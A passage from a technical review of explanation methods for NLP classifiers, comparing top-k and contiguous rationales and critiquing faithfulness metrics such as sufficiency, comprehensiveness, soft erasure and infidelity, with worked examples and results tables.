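$$\Omega(z) = \lambda_1 \max\left(0, \frac{|z|}{L} - d\right) + \lambda_2 \sum_t \frac{|z_t - z_{t-1}|}{L-1}$$

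Here $|z|$ is the number of selected tokens, $L$ is the length of the text and $d$ is the target share. For a text of 101 tokens with a target of 20% and 20 tokens selected from its interior, the length term is zero. The sum in the second term is 0.02 if the selected tokens form a single span, 0.04 if they form two separate phrases of ten tokens each, and 0.40 if they are 20 isolated words.

A penalty allows two separate phrases when the improvement in prediction outweighs the small added penalty, while FRESH's contiguous rule allows only one. In "the acting is not bad and the music is lovely", a system with such a penalty could select "not bad" and "lovely" and skip the words between them.

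Later systems kept the idea in altered forms. *Enhancing the Rationale-Input Alignment for Self-explaining Rationalization* (2023) describes a version that keeps the selected share close to a set level by penalizing selections that are too small as well as too large. *Hopfield-Fenchel-Young Networks* (2024) still presents penalties for length and scattered words as standard in this kind of model.

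Guerreiro and Martins (2021), in *SPECTRA*, reward adjacent words instead of penalising gaps. With a single bonus $r$ for every pair of selected neighbours, their system looks for the selection that maximises

$$\sum_i s_i z_i + r \sum_i z_i z_{i+1}$$

within a limit on the number of words. In the example sentence, the leave-one-out scores are 3 for "not", 1 for "bad" and 2 for "lovely". With a limit of two words, "not" and "lovely" total 5, while "not bad" totals 4 + r. The scattered pair wins if r is below 1 and the phrase wins if r is above 1. The two selection rules are thus the ends of a scale, at least when all the scores are positive: r = 0 gives the top-k rationale, and a large enough r gives a single span.

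Guerreiro and Martins also compared the two fixed rules in systems that train selection and prediction together. For the basic version of Lei and colleagues' model, top-k gave an F1 of 0.84 on IMDB and 0.92 on AGNews, while spans gave 0.65 and 0.86. These gaps are larger than those in FRESH, possibly because the researchers applied the rules only at test time, so the predictor had not trained on text cut that way. FRESH trains its second classifier on the same kind of rationale that it receives at test time.

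Joint training is also less stable. Jain and colleagues tried 20 settings of the two penalty weights for each dataset, and in many runs the system selected either the whole text or nothing. Even with the best setting, F1 for spans on SST ranged from 0.49 to 0.83 across seeds.

### The reader study

Jain and colleagues expected people to prefer spans, whatever the effect on F1. They drew 100 test texts from Movies and 100 from MultiRC and showed each rationale to three workers on the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk. The workers guessed the label, rated their confidence from 1 to 4 and rated how easy the text was to read and understand from 1 to 5. For each text, the researchers took the majority label and the average ratings. Besides FRESH's rationales, they tested human rationales, selections from Lei and colleagues' system and random selections of the same length.

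| Rationale | Movies, correct labels | Movies, readability | MultiRC, correct labels | MultiRC, readability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 99% | 3.82 | 87% | 4.16 |
| FRESH, contiguous | 92% | 3.88 | 69% | 3.68 |
| FRESH, top-k | 87% | 3.63 | 65% | 2.50 |
| Random, contiguous | 84% | 3.80 | 65% | 3.49 |
| Random, scattered words | 65% | 2.07 | 58% | 2.39 |

Workers rated FRESH's spans easier to read than its top words, by 0.25 points on Movies and 1.18 on MultiRC. Comparing random selections isolates the effect of contiguity better, because they don't depend on attribution scores. Workers rated random spans easier to read than random scattered words, by 1.73 points on Movies and 1.10 on MultiRC.

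The same control shows that readability is not evidence of a good selection. On Movies, a span from a random place in the review scored 3.80 for readability, almost the same as FRESH's 3.88 and the human rationales' 3.82. Any unbroken passage of a film review is about equally readable, whether or not it was related to the classifier's prediction.

On Movies, workers' correct guesses are only weak evidence that FRESH selects better spans than chance, because random spans also usually reveal the verdict. Test reviews average 795 tokens, so a random span contains about 240, and workers could identify the verdict from it 84% of the time, compared with 92% for FRESH's spans. With 100 texts for each figure, the 8-point gap is less than two standard errors if the samples are treated as independent, so it could be chance. The result is clearer for top-k rationales because scattered random words reveal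 much less. Workers labelled 87% of reviews correctly from FRESH's top words and 65% from random ones.

Lei and colleagues' system shows that readable spans can be of little use. On Movies, its spans were the most readable, at 4.17, above even the human rationales. On MultiRC, its spans scored 3.63 for readability, but workers got only 57% of the labels right, about as many as if they had always given the more common answer. Workers were slightly more confident with these spans than with FRESH's (2.90 against 2.78), although they made more mistakes.

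Guerreiro and Martins cite the FRESH study as "some evidence" that contiguity makes rationales easier to read. Their own comparison with human rationales is less favourable to spans. Across three versions of Lei and colleagues' system, spans matched the human annotations for beer reviews much better than top words did, with token-level F1 scores of 0.35 to 0.42 for spans and 0.17 to 0.27 for top words. On hotel reviews the two were about equal. The annotators had marked whole sentences in both datasets, which gives spans an advantage regardless of their quality.

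### Does the objection to heat maps also apply to rationales?

Jain and colleagues object to heat maps of attention weights because BERT-type networks mix information between positions. By the second-to-last layer, where FRESH gets its attention scores, one word's position may hold information from every other word in the text.

A rationale selected using the weights in a heat map has the same fault as the heat map when used to explain the support model. Suppose the network has stored the meaning of "the acting is not bad" at the position of "is". The heat map colours "is" strongly, the top-k rule selects "is", and the contiguous rule selects a window that includes it. A span has a small advantage if the information came from neighbouring words, since "is not bad" would contain them. But attention can carry information across the whole text, and the contiguous rule does not trace its source.

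FRESH avoids the problem for its second classifier because that classifier starts again from the words. If the rationale contains "is" without "not bad", the second classifier does not receive the information that the support model had stored at "is". The F1 results therefore indirectly test the objection. On SST, about three words chosen by attention are enough for an F1 of 0.81, so the positions with high weights must often hold words that are informative on their own. It remains unknown whether the support model relied on those words. The second classifier also mixes information across positions, so a heat map of its attention within the rationale would be open to the same criticism.

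The objection concerns the layer at which a method measures importance, not the use of colour. Leave-one-out erasure removes a word from the input, so its influence disappears from every position. Gradient times input traces the effect back to the word's original embedding. Heat maps of these scores can still hide interactions, but the scores apply to the words themselves rather than to the mixture stored at each position. With attention weights, readers can confuse the two, and showing the top words or a span instead of a heat map does not prevent this unless a second classifier also replaces the support model.

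Chrysostomou and Aletras tried to reduce the mixing in the support model itself. They added a training penalty that shifts the model's attention towards words ranked highly by TextRank, a keyword-finding algorithm. On SST, the second classifier's F1 rose from 0.83 to 0.87 with top-k rationales and from 0.82 to 0.83 with spans. On AGNews and MultiRC, top-k results did not change, and spans did slightly worse. The gain on SST means the new attention weights picked out more informative words, which could happen without any reduction in mixing.

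## Deleting top words or spans from a fixed classifier's input

Erasure tests rationales without changing the existing classifier, whereas FRESH trains a second classifier on them. Chrysostomou and Aletras applied erasure to both top-k words and contiguous spans in *Flexible Instance-Specific Rationalization of NLP Models*, their 2022 paper on choosing rationales separately for each text.

They used four datasets from the FRESH experiments (SST, AGNews, MultiRC and Evidence Inference), with the same rationale lengths and kinds of classifier. Texts average 18 words in SST, 36 in AGNews, 305 in MultiRC and 363 in Evidence Inference, so a 10% rationale for a medical abstract in Evidence Inference is about 36 words long. The scores came from six attribution methods (attention, scaled attention, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients, DeepLift and LIME), with random scores as a baseline.

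### Normalised sufficiency and comprehensiveness

A fall of 0.2 in probability is large if deleting the whole text lowers the probability by 0.25, and modest if it lowers it by 0.9. Chrysostomou and Aletras therefore adopt a proposal by Carton, Rathore and Tan to divide each change by the effect of removing everything. They first reverse sufficiency so that higher is better:

$$\text{Suff}(r) = 1 - \max\bigl(0,\; p_{\hat{y}}(x) - p_{\hat{y}}(r)\bigr)$$

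They then normalise both measures, with $\text{Suff}(0)$ as the value for an input whose embeddings are all zero:

$$\text{NormSuff}(r) = \frac{\text{Suff}(r) - \text{Suff}(0)}{1 - \text{Suff}(0)} \qquad \text{NormComp}(r) = \frac{\max\bigl(0,\; p_{\hat{y}}(x) - p_{\hat{y}}(x \setminus r)\bigr)}{1 - \text{Suff}(0)}$$

The denominator is simply the fall in probability when nothing is left of the text. Writing it as $D$ gives a shorter form of the first measure:

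$$\text{NormSuff}(r) = 1 - \frac{\max\bigl(0,\; p_{\hat{y}}(x) - p_{\hat{y}}(r)\bigr)}{D}$$

In the invented example "the acting is not bad and the music is lovely", the classifier assigns a probability of 0.953 to the full sentence and 0.5 to an empty one, so $D$ is 0.453.

| Rationale | Normalised sufficiency | Normalised comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|
| not, lovely | 0.84 | 1.84 |
| not bad | 0.51 | 0.16 |
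| is lovely | 0.84 | 0.49 |
| not, bad, lovely | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The three words that the classifier uses now score 1 on both measures. The 1.84 for "not, lovely" is again due to the "bad" left in the input. Chrysostomou and Aletras describe the measure as bounded between 0 and 1, but that requires a cap, which the formula lacks. With a cap, "not, lovely" and "not, bad, lovely" tie on comprehensiveness.

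Normalisation also makes the scores unstable when $D$ is small. If the classifier gives a probability of 0.60 to the full text and 0.55 to the empty input, a fall of 0.04 gives a comprehensiveness of 0.8. If those probabilities are 0.99 and 0.50, the same fall gives 0.08.

### Top words and spans at the same length

The table shows the average scores at the fixed rationale lengths. Higher is better throughout.

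| Dataset | Sufficiency, top-k | Sufficiency, contiguous | Comprehensiveness, top-k | Comprehensiveness, contiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.54 | 0.46 |
| MultiRC | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.42 | 0.47 |
| AGNews | 0.37 | 0.41 | 0.28 | 0.17 |
| Evidence Inference | 0.43 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.55 |

On SST, AGNews and Evidence Inference, spans have higher sufficiency and top-k words have higher comprehensiveness. On MultiRC, both results are reversed. The largest gap is on Evidence Inference, where a span of about 36 words gives twice the sufficiency of the same number of separate words.

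Each figure comes from whichever of six attribution methods scored best in that setting, so the top-k and span results on a dataset may come from different methods. The table therefore does not show how the two rules compare when applied to the same attribution scores. Choosing the best method after seeing the results also makes every figure somewhat optimistic.

One explanation for the usual pattern is that a span keeps a phrase together, which helps when the classifier sees only the rationale. Top-k words can cover evidence in several places, which helps when the aim is to remove all of it. For example, a medical abstract may report its main result more than once. Deleting a span that contains one report leaves the others intact, while deleting scattered words can damage all of them.

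Chrysostomou and Aletras also checked how often the classifier kept its original prediction after they deleted the rationale. They computed macro F1 with the full-text predictions as the correct answers, so a lower F1 means a more influential rationale. Deleting top-k words gave a lower F1 than deleting a contiguous span on all four datasets. The gap was largest on Evidence Inference (33 against 55) and smallest on MultiRC (67 against 69). On AGNews, F1 was still 89 after they deleted a span covering a fifth of the article, so most predictions stayed the same.

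### Choosing a rationale for each text

Since no method or form was best everywhere, Chrysostomou and Aletras proposed choosing the attribution method, the length and the form separately for each text. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Compute scores for the text with each of the six methods.
2. For each method, form top-k rationales and contiguous rationales of increasing length, up to the fixed length for that dataset.
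3. Mask each candidate in turn and run the classifier on what remains.
4. Keep the candidate whose removal changes the output most.

For most of their results they measured the change by the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the class probabilities before and after masking. With $Y$ and $Y^m$ as the two sets of probabilities and $\mu$ as their average, it is

$$\text{JSD}(Y, Y^m) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_j Y_j \log\frac{Y_j}{\mu_j} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_j Y^m_j \log\frac{Y^m_j}{\mu_j}$$

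It is zero when masking leaves the probabilities unchanged and grows with the difference between the two sets of probabilities. For the example sentence, masking "not" and "lovely" gives 0.41, while masking "not", "bad" and "lovely" gives 0.14, so the two-word rationale also scores better on this criterion.

Testing every length is slow on long texts, so the researchers increased the length in steps of 2% of the text. For Evidence Inference, that leaves five lengths up to the 10% limit, which makes 60 candidates with six methods and two forms. The larger steps cut the average time for one method's top-k search from 1.99 seconds per abstract to 0.26. (Other approaches set the length from the scores alone, with no further runs of the classifier.)

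The next table shows comprehensiveness as the search gets more freedom. The first four rows use only top-k words.

| Chosen separately for each text | SST | MultiRC | AGNews | Evidence Inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.54 | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.80 |
| Length | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.27 | 0.82 |
| Attribution method | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.84 |
| Method and length | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.39 | 0.86 |
| Method, length and form | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.41 | 0.88 |

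Most of the gain comes from choosing the method. Choosing only the length changes comprehensiveness little, but it shortens the average rationale from 20% of the text to about 16% on SST and AGNews and to 15% on MultiRC, and from 10% to 7% on Evidence Inference.

Sufficiency does not improve in the same way. When the search makes all three choices, sufficiency is 0.60 on SST, 0.06 on MultiRC, 0.39 on AGNews and 0.49 on Evidence Inference, each lower than with the better fixed form. Fixed spans reached 0.85 on Evidence Inference. The search could have chosen spans there too, but it selected candidates whose deletion changed the classifier's prediction more.

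Shorter rationales explain part of the loss. When Chrysostomou and Aletras tested span lengths on Evidence Inference in steps of 5%, the average rationale covered 8.4% of the text, with a sufficiency of 0.84 and a comprehensiveness of 0.62. Testing every length reduced the average to 6.1%, lowered sufficiency to 0.68 and raised comprehensiveness, the target of the search, to 0.70.

### Why comprehensiveness was bound to rise

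The search selects the rationale whose deletion changes the output most, and comprehensiveness measures how far the same deletion lowers the predicted class's probability. Chrysostomou and Aletras measured the change in output with the Jensen-Shannon divergence and also tried alternatives. One alternative was the fall in the predicted class's probability, which is the formula for unnormalised comprehensiveness, and it gave almost the same results as the divergence.

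With two classes, as in SST and MultiRC, choosing the candidate with the largest Jensen-Shannon divergence is nearly equivalent to choosing the one with the highest comprehensiveness. The divergence grows as the predicted class's probability moves away from its original value in either direction, so both criteria pick the same candidate among those that lower the probability. They can disagree only when masking some other candidate raises it.

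If the search maximises comprehensiveness directly, its average can never be lower than that of the best fixed choice among the same candidates. With $c_j(t)$ as the comprehensiveness of candidate $j$ on text $t$, and $T$ texts:

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t} \max_j c_j(t) \;\ge\; \max_j \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t} c_j(t)$$

Suppose method A scores 0.8 on one text and 0.2 on another, and method B scores 0.2 and 0.8. Each averages 0.5, but picking the better one for each text averages 0.8. Picking this way would score at least as high as any single method even if all the candidates were random. Chrysostomou and Aletras report statistically significant gains in comprehensiveness over each single method, but significance doesn't resolve this objection, because the selection procedure itself produces the gain.

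The small fall on SST when the search chose only the length, from 0.54 to 0.52, seems to contradict the inequality. Rounding may explain this. A fifth of an 18-word sentence is 3.6 words, so the search may have stopped one word short of the fixed-length rationale.

Some of the evidence does not depend on the circular comparison. When the search chose only the attribution method, its top-k rationales were significantly more sufficient than those of a single method in 18 of 24 comparisons. Removing scaled attention from the six methods lowered comprehensiveness on Evidence Inference from 0.84 to 0.70, so the quality of the candidates matters, not only their number. Running the search on six random rankings would show how much of the gain comes from the number of candidates alone.

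A medical abstract in the paper shows a further limit of both measures. The classifier wrongly predicted that a treatment had significantly increased a score, when the abstract reported no significant difference at 12 months. The fixed-length rationale included the passage with the correct answer, while the shorter one chosen by the search contained only words about a significant difference at earlier dates. The shorter rationale explains the mistake more believably, yet both had perfect scores for sufficiency and comprehensiveness.

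### Texts from other domains and later years

In 2022, Chrysostomou and Aletras tested whether a classifier's explanations become less faithful when it does worse on a new kind of text. They trained BERT on one set of reviews, tested it on others without retraining, and averaged the normalised measures over the top 2%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words. Here are the results for the classifier trained on Yelp reviews, with scaled attention as the attribution method.

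| Test texts | Classifier's F1 | Sufficiency, random words | Sufficiency, scaled attention | Comprehensiveness, random words | Comprehensiveness, scaled attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 96.9 | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| SST | 86.8 | 0.41 | 0.45 | 0.17 | 0.24 |
| IMDB | 88.6 | 0.18 | 0.34 | 0.19 | 0.34 |

The classifier's F1 is ten points lower on SST than on Yelp, but both faithfulness scores for scaled attention are higher. The scores for random words are higher too, and their sufficiency rises by more, so scaled attention's advantage in sufficiency shrinks from 0.09 to 0.04. On IMDB, its advantage over random words is larger than on Yelp on both measures. A researcher who looked only at the raw scores would conclude that the explanations were better on both SST and IMDB than on Yelp.

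Chrysostomou and Aletras call such increases misleading and recommend trusting an attribution method on new kinds of text only if it beats random scores. Several methods fail this test. For a classifier trained on reviews of musical instruments and tested on groceries, random words have a comprehensiveness of 0.27, compared with 0.25 for DeepLift and 0.22 for attention. Scaled attention reaches 0.51 and beats the random baseline in every combination they tested.

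In *On the Impact of Temporal Concept Drift on Model Explanations*, Zhao, Chrysostomou and colleagues (2022) score attribution methods relative to the random baseline. A score of 2 means that a method's top-k words do twice as well as random words, and a score below 1 means they do worse. They trained classifiers on older texts and tested them on texts from the same period and two later periods, using eight attribution methods and six datasets. The table gives their results for scaled attention on two of the datasets. The FactCheck dataset consists of stories to classify as truthful or misinformation.

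| Dataset and test period | Classifier's F1 | Sufficiency relative to random | Comprehensiveness relative to random |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGNews, same period as training | 89.1 | 1.51 | 2.95 |
| AGNews, 2007 | 87.5 | 1.48 | 2.96 |
| AGNews, early 2008 | 85.5 | 1.49 | 3.08 |
| FactCheck, same period as training | 71.1 | 2.80 | 2.85 |
| FactCheck, May 2019 to May 2020 | 70.6 | 1.15 | 0.99 |
| FactCheck, May 2020 to July 2021 | 73.5 | 1.26 | 1.06 |

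The classifier's accuracy does not predict these scores. On AGNews, its F1 falls while the scores hold steady. On FactCheck, its F1 hardly changes, but comprehensiveness drops from nearly three times the random level to about the same as random. Zhao and colleagues write that scaled attention beats the random baseline by a large margin in all settings, but their own FactCheck results contradict this. The ratios also do not show whether deleting the top words began to matter less or deleting random words began to matter more.

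Zhao and colleagues found a second reason to doubt sufficiency, which ranked DeepLift and gradient times input in the opposite order from FRESH. On AGNews texts from the training period, DeepLift's rationales were less sufficient than random words (0.93), while those of gradient times input were more sufficient (1.32). Yet a second classifier trained on DeepLift's rationales reached an F1 of 86.7, compared with 81.5 for gradient times input. DeepLift also did better when the second classifiers were trained to reproduce the original classifier's predictions. On later Yelp reviews, the second classifier matched about 80% of those predictions with DeepLift's rationales and 55% with those of gradient times input. They conclude that sufficiency is not a trustworthy measure of faithfulness.

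The conflict alone does not show which measure is wrong. A second classifier can do well with words that the original classifier did not use. It was also trained on text fragments, which the original classifier does not receive until the sufficiency test.

### Are the shortened texts a fair test?

If the predicted probability falls after a deletion, the classifier may have lost evidence, or the shortened text may only be unlike its training data. Sundararajan and colleagues had warned of the second problem for images, and Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) call it the out-of-distribution problem in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*.

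Broken text complicates the comparison between top-k words and spans. Deleting scattered words breaks up many phrases, while deleting a span leaves normal text on either side of one gap. Keeping only scattered words produces a list, while keeping only a span produces a readable phrase. If broken text itself made the classifier less confident in its original prediction, top-k rationales would score better on comprehensiveness and spans on sufficiency, whichever words were selected. Chrysostomou and Aletras found this pattern on SST, AGNews and Evidence Inference, but it could also arise because spans preserve phrases and top-k words cover more of the evidence. Subtracting the scores of random spans from those of the selected spans, and the scores of random scattered words from those of the top-k words, would help distinguish these explanations, because random selections break up the text in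 the same way.

One response is to train the model on texts with missing words, so that deletion no longer produces unfamiliar inputs. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) justify this in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* with two requirements for a faithful attribution. Its scores must predict the effect of changing the input, and the changed inputs must be of a kind the model was trained on. Without the second condition, they argue, the output after a deletion reflects how the model extrapolates rather than what the deleted word contributed.

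Madsen and colleagues at Guide Labs apply the idea to the company's own language model, Steerling-8B. During training, a program draws a masking level between 0 and 1 for each text, masks each token with that probability, and has the model reconstruct the masked tokens. The model is thus trained on texts with anything from a few gaps to almost nothing left, and it learns to treat a mask as "no information at this position". For ordinary classifiers, the Guide Labs team credits a 2024 paper by Madsen and others with introducing masking during fine-tuning, the stage at which a pre-trained model learns a particular task.

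This reply is a problem for post-hoc explanation because adding such training to a classifier already in use produces a different classifier, and the explanations then apply to the new one. Even if the new classifier is just as accurate, it may rely on different words.

Random masking also prepares a model better for top-k rationales than for spans. There are 4,845 ways to mask four tokens out of 20, and only 17 of them form an unbroken span. If each token is masked independently with the same probability, all 4,845 are equally likely, so about one in 285 training texts with four masks would have them side by side. A fair comparison of the two forms might therefore also need training texts with whole spans masked. Soft erasure instead removes only part of each word's embedding, in proportion to the word's score.

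Replacing words with a mask instead of deleting them can still produce unfamiliar input for a model trained without masks. Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025), in *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, tried both and got similar sufficiency scores, including for Pythia and GPT-Neo, which were pre-trained without masks. This suggests that the choice between the two has little effect, but both kinds of input could be unfamiliar to the classifier.

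### What sufficiency measures

In November 2025, Kamp and colleagues also questioned what sufficiency measures about a rationale, even when the test inputs cause no problems. They tested four small language models using human rationales rather than ones chosen by attribution scores, on tasks that included sentiment analysis, hate speech detection and argument recognition. They used the original formula for sufficiency, in which a lower value is better. They reasoned that if a low value meant the rationale was highly informative, models should tend to classify such texts correctly.

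They mostly found no such tendency, and sometimes found the opposite. They compared the 10% of texts with the highest sufficiency values, nominally the worst, with the 10% that had the lowest. On the task where training with human rationales had helped each model most, the trained version of BERT was 62 percentage points more accurate on the high-value texts than on the low-value ones. The gap was 75 points for GPT-Neo but only 9 for Pythia and 1 for ModernBERT.

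Some of this follows from how sufficiency is calculated, because Kamp and colleagues use the probability of the correct label, not of the predicted one. A sufficiency value of 0.8 requires the correct label to have a probability of at least 0.8 with the full text, so the model's prediction must be right. A value of −0.8 requires a probability of at most 0.2, so in a two-class task the prediction must be wrong. This applies strictly only to the original models used to calculate sufficiency, but versions trained with rationales probably agree with them on many texts.

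Kamp and colleagues' interpretation of sufficiency does not depend on that result. Sufficiency compares the rationale with the full text, so it measures how much the remaining words change the prediction, and they propose calling it "contextual impact". If a rationale and the full text both give a probability of 0.60, the rationale has a perfect sufficiency of 0. A rationale that gives 0.95 when the full text gives 0.99 gets a worse score, 0.04, although it is much stronger evidence for the class.

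The words outside a rationale can also count against the prediction. In one SST review, the human rationale "the greatest family-oriented" gave a higher probability of a positive label than the whole text did. The original sufficiency formula gives a negative value here. The normalised version used by Chrysostomou and Aletras replaces negative differences with zero, so it would give such a rationale the same perfect score as one that reproduced the full-text probability exactly. A span with high normalised sufficiency may therefore contain everything needed for the prediction, or it may leave out words that lowered the predicted probability.

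## Testing the graded scores behind a heat map

Sufficiency and comprehensiveness test only which words are selected, but a heat map gives every word its own score. Two heat maps with the same top k words therefore get the same results on both metrics, even if one gives most of the weight to a single word and the other spreads it evenly.

For the invented classifier's prediction on "the acting is not bad and the music is lovely", leave-one-out erasure gives "not", "bad" and "lovely" scores of 3, 1 and 2, while their Shapley values are 1.5, −0.5 and 2. With k = 2, both methods select "not" and "lovely". Deleting those two words can't show whether a heat map should colour "bad" as evidence for or against the positive prediction.

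Averaging over several rationale lengths, as DeYoung and colleagues do, tests more of the ranking but not the distances between scores. Three words scored 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1 get the same test result as they would if they were scored 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3.

### Erasing part of every word

Zhao and Aletras (2023), in *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, propose erasing every word in proportion to its score. Their method, soft erasure, sets some of the numbers in each word's embedding to zero. For token $i$ with embedding $x_i$ and score $a_i$, a program draws a random list $e_i$ of ones and zeros and multiplies the two element by element:

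$$x'_i = x_i \odot e_i$$

In the soft sufficiency test, each element of $e_i$ is 1 with probability $a_i$, so high-scoring words stay mostly intact. In the soft comprehensiveness test, the probability is $1 - a_i$, so high-scoring words lose the most. If an embedding has 768 numbers, a word with a score of 0.75 keeps about 576 of them in the first test and about 192 in the second.

The classifier then runs on the altered text. Soft sufficiency and soft comprehensiveness use the same normalised formulas as before, but the altered text replaces the rationale in soft sufficiency and the text without the rationale in soft comprehensiveness. Higher scores are better for both, and neither requires choosing a rationale length. Zhao and Aletras also tried adding random noise to the embeddings and weakening the attention to each word, but setting elements to zero worked better.

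The scores have to lie between 0 and 1 because they serve as probabilities. Signed scores therefore need converting first. If a program does this by taking absolute values, "bad" loses as much of its embedding with a score of −0.5 as with 0.5.

### Real scores against random ones

Nobody has a record of a classifier's true reasons, so researchers can't check a faithfulness metric directly. Zhao and Aletras used an indirect test called diagnosticity, which Chun Sik Chan, Huanqi Kong and Liang Guanqing had proposed in 2022. Diagnosticity is the share of comparisons in which the metric rates an attribution method's scores as more faithful than random scores for the same text. The test assumes that attribution scores are usually more faithful than random ones, so a useful metric should have a diagnosticity well above 0.5.

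Zhao and Aletras used the same four datasets and kinds of classifier as Chrysostomou and Aletras did in their erasure tests, and all of the same attribution methods except LIME. For hard erasure, which removes or keeps whole words, Zhao and Aletras averaged the results over the same five rationale lengths as DeYoung and colleagues.

| Metric | SST | Evidence Inference | AGNews | MultiRC | Average |
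|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard comprehensiveness | 0.409 | 0.315 | 0.416 | 0.434 | 0.394 |
| Soft comprehensiveness | 0.431 | 0.628 | 0.649 | 0.406 | 0.529 |
| Hard sufficiency | 0.384 | 0.344 | 0.385 | 0.282 | 0.349 |
| Soft sufficiency | 0.467 | 0.560 | 0.294 | 0.527 | 0.462 |

Soft erasure does better on average, but only soft comprehensiveness exceeds 0.5, and only slightly. With the other three metrics, real scores win fewer than half of the comparisons. Ties may partly explain this, since the formula counts only outright wins and all four metrics treat any rise in probability as no change.

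In Zhao and Aletras's detailed results, soft erasure does better than hard erasure in 28 of 40 comparisons, does worse in 11 and ties in one. Each comparison is for one combination of dataset, attribution method and measure. They describe the advantage of soft erasure as consistent, but soft sufficiency does worse than hard on AGNews, and soft comprehensiveness does worse than hard on MultiRC. The paper's text swaps the two datasets when it reports these exceptions.

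The AGNews results also vary surprisingly little across the five attribution methods. Diagnosticity is between 0.640 and 0.658 for soft comprehensiveness and between 0.283 and 0.302 for soft sufficiency. The methods work in very different ways, so the metrics may have been measuring something other than the quality of each method's scores.

### A perfect result for an empty heat map

Suppose a heat map gives every word a score of 1. The comprehensiveness test then removes the whole text, and the sufficiency test removes nothing. The map gets a perfect 1 on both soft metrics with any classifier, although it doesn't show which words matter.

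One of Zhao and Aletras's examples may be a case of this. Integrated Gradients gave the words of a sports story nearly equal scores, which had a soft comprehensiveness of 0.997 and a soft sufficiency of 0.962, compared with 0.003 and 0.315 for random scores. Hard comprehensiveness was similar for the two, at 0.186 and 0.194. Zhao and Aletras treat the example as a strength of soft erasure, because hard erasure cannot properly assess a classifier that weighs all the words about equally. But if the nearly equal scores were also close to 1, they would have produced equally good results for a classifier that relied on a single word.

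The size of the scores matters in less extreme cases too. Scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 are proportional to scores of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, so both sets produce the same heat map after scaling. But the larger scores remove three times as much of the text in the comprehensiveness test. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) calls such comparisons unfair and proposes adjusting the scores first so that every method keeps the same expected share of the input. With a target of 50%, a map of equal scores would keep a random half of every embedding and lose its advantage.

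The diagnosticity results predate this correction, so they may partly reflect a difference in average size between real and random scores. *ReAGent* (2024) and *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) use the original metrics to compare attribution methods for models that generate text, and *Comparing Explanation Faithfulness between Multilingual and Monolingual Fine-tuned Language Models* (2024) uses them alongside hard erasure.

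Zhao and Aletras recommend evaluating all the scores together and treating the choice between top words and a heat map as purely practical. This makes sense for choosing an attribution method, but a good result for the full set of scores does not show that the top words are adequate for a reader who sees only those.

### Infidelity: predicting the effect of a change

Soft erasure rewards a large or small change in the classifier's output, but it doesn't check whether the scores predict the size of that change. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, define a measure that does:

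$$\text{INFD} = \mathbb{E}_{I}\Bigl[\bigl(I^{\top}\phi - [f(x) - f(x - I)]\bigr)^2\Bigr]$$

Here $\phi$ is the list of scores, $f$ is the classifier's output, and $I$ is a change to the input drawn from a distribution that the evaluator chooses. Infidelity is the average squared difference between the predicted and actual changes in output, so lower is better.

When the changes are deletions of words, the prediction is simply the sum of their scores. With $S$ as the set of deleted words and $F$ as the logit:

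$$\text{INFD} = \mathbb{E}_{S}\Bigl[\Bigl(\sum_{i \in S} s_i - [F(x) - F(x \setminus S)]\Bigr)^2\Bigr]$$

The next table applies this to the example sentence.

| Words deleted | Actual fall in logit | Leave-one-out prediction | Squared error | Shapley prediction | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| not | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1.5 | 2.25 |
| bad | 1 | 1 | 0 | −0.5 | 2.25 |
| lovely | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
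| not, bad | 1 | 4 | 9 | 1 | 0 |

For the three single deletions, the mean squared error is 0 for leave-one-out and 1.5 for Shapley values. For the joint deletion of "not" and "bad", it is 9 for leave-one-out and 0 for Shapley values. The two heat maps have the same top-2 rationale, but which one is more faithful depends on the deletions tested.

The joint deletion can decide the result even when it is uncommon. If a test uses it with probability $p$ and otherwise deletes one of the three words at random, the expected error is $9p$ for leave-one-out and $1.5(1-p)$ for Shapley values, so Shapley values have the lower expected error when $p$ is above 1/7.

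In a test where all four deletions are equally likely, leave-one-out has an error of 2.25 and Shapley values have an error of 1.125. The best possible scores, which are 2 for "not", 0 for "bad" and 2 for "lovely", have an error of 0.75. Sarpong and Commey explain that, once the distribution of changes is fixed, finding these scores is a least-squares problem. The error can't reach zero here because no scores for "not" and "bad" can match both the effects of deleting each word alone and the effect of deleting them together.

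### Each method has a test that it wins

Yeh and colleagues prove that several familiar methods minimise infidelity for particular kinds of change to the input. Leave-one-out is optimal when features are deleted one at a time, and the gradient is optimal when the changes are vanishingly small. When the only change is to replace the whole input with a baseline, any scores that satisfy completeness are optimal.

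Shapley values correspond to a mixture of deletions of different sizes. A set of $t$ features out of $d$ gets a weight proportional to

$$\frac{1}{\binom{d}{t}\, t\,(d-t)}$$

Very small and very large sets therefore count most. For $t = d$ the weight is infinite, which forces the scores to add up to the effect of deleting everything. An evaluator's choice of distribution may therefore determine which method scores best.

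Yeh and colleagues tested infidelity only on images. They delete square patches and argue against deleting scattered pixels, because neighbouring pixels still contain nearly the same information. A comparable test for text would delete whole phrases, which would suit heat maps that people read phrase by phrase. In the example, deleting "not bad" as a phrase favours Shapley values.

They also ran a small study of whether low infidelity helps people. They trained one model to recognise a bird or frog from its picture and another to recognise it from a caption beside the picture. Sixteen participants then used heat maps to guess which half of the input each model relied on.

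| Heat map | Infidelity (lower is better) | Correct guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.55 | 47% |
| Smoothed gradient | 0.38 | 50% |
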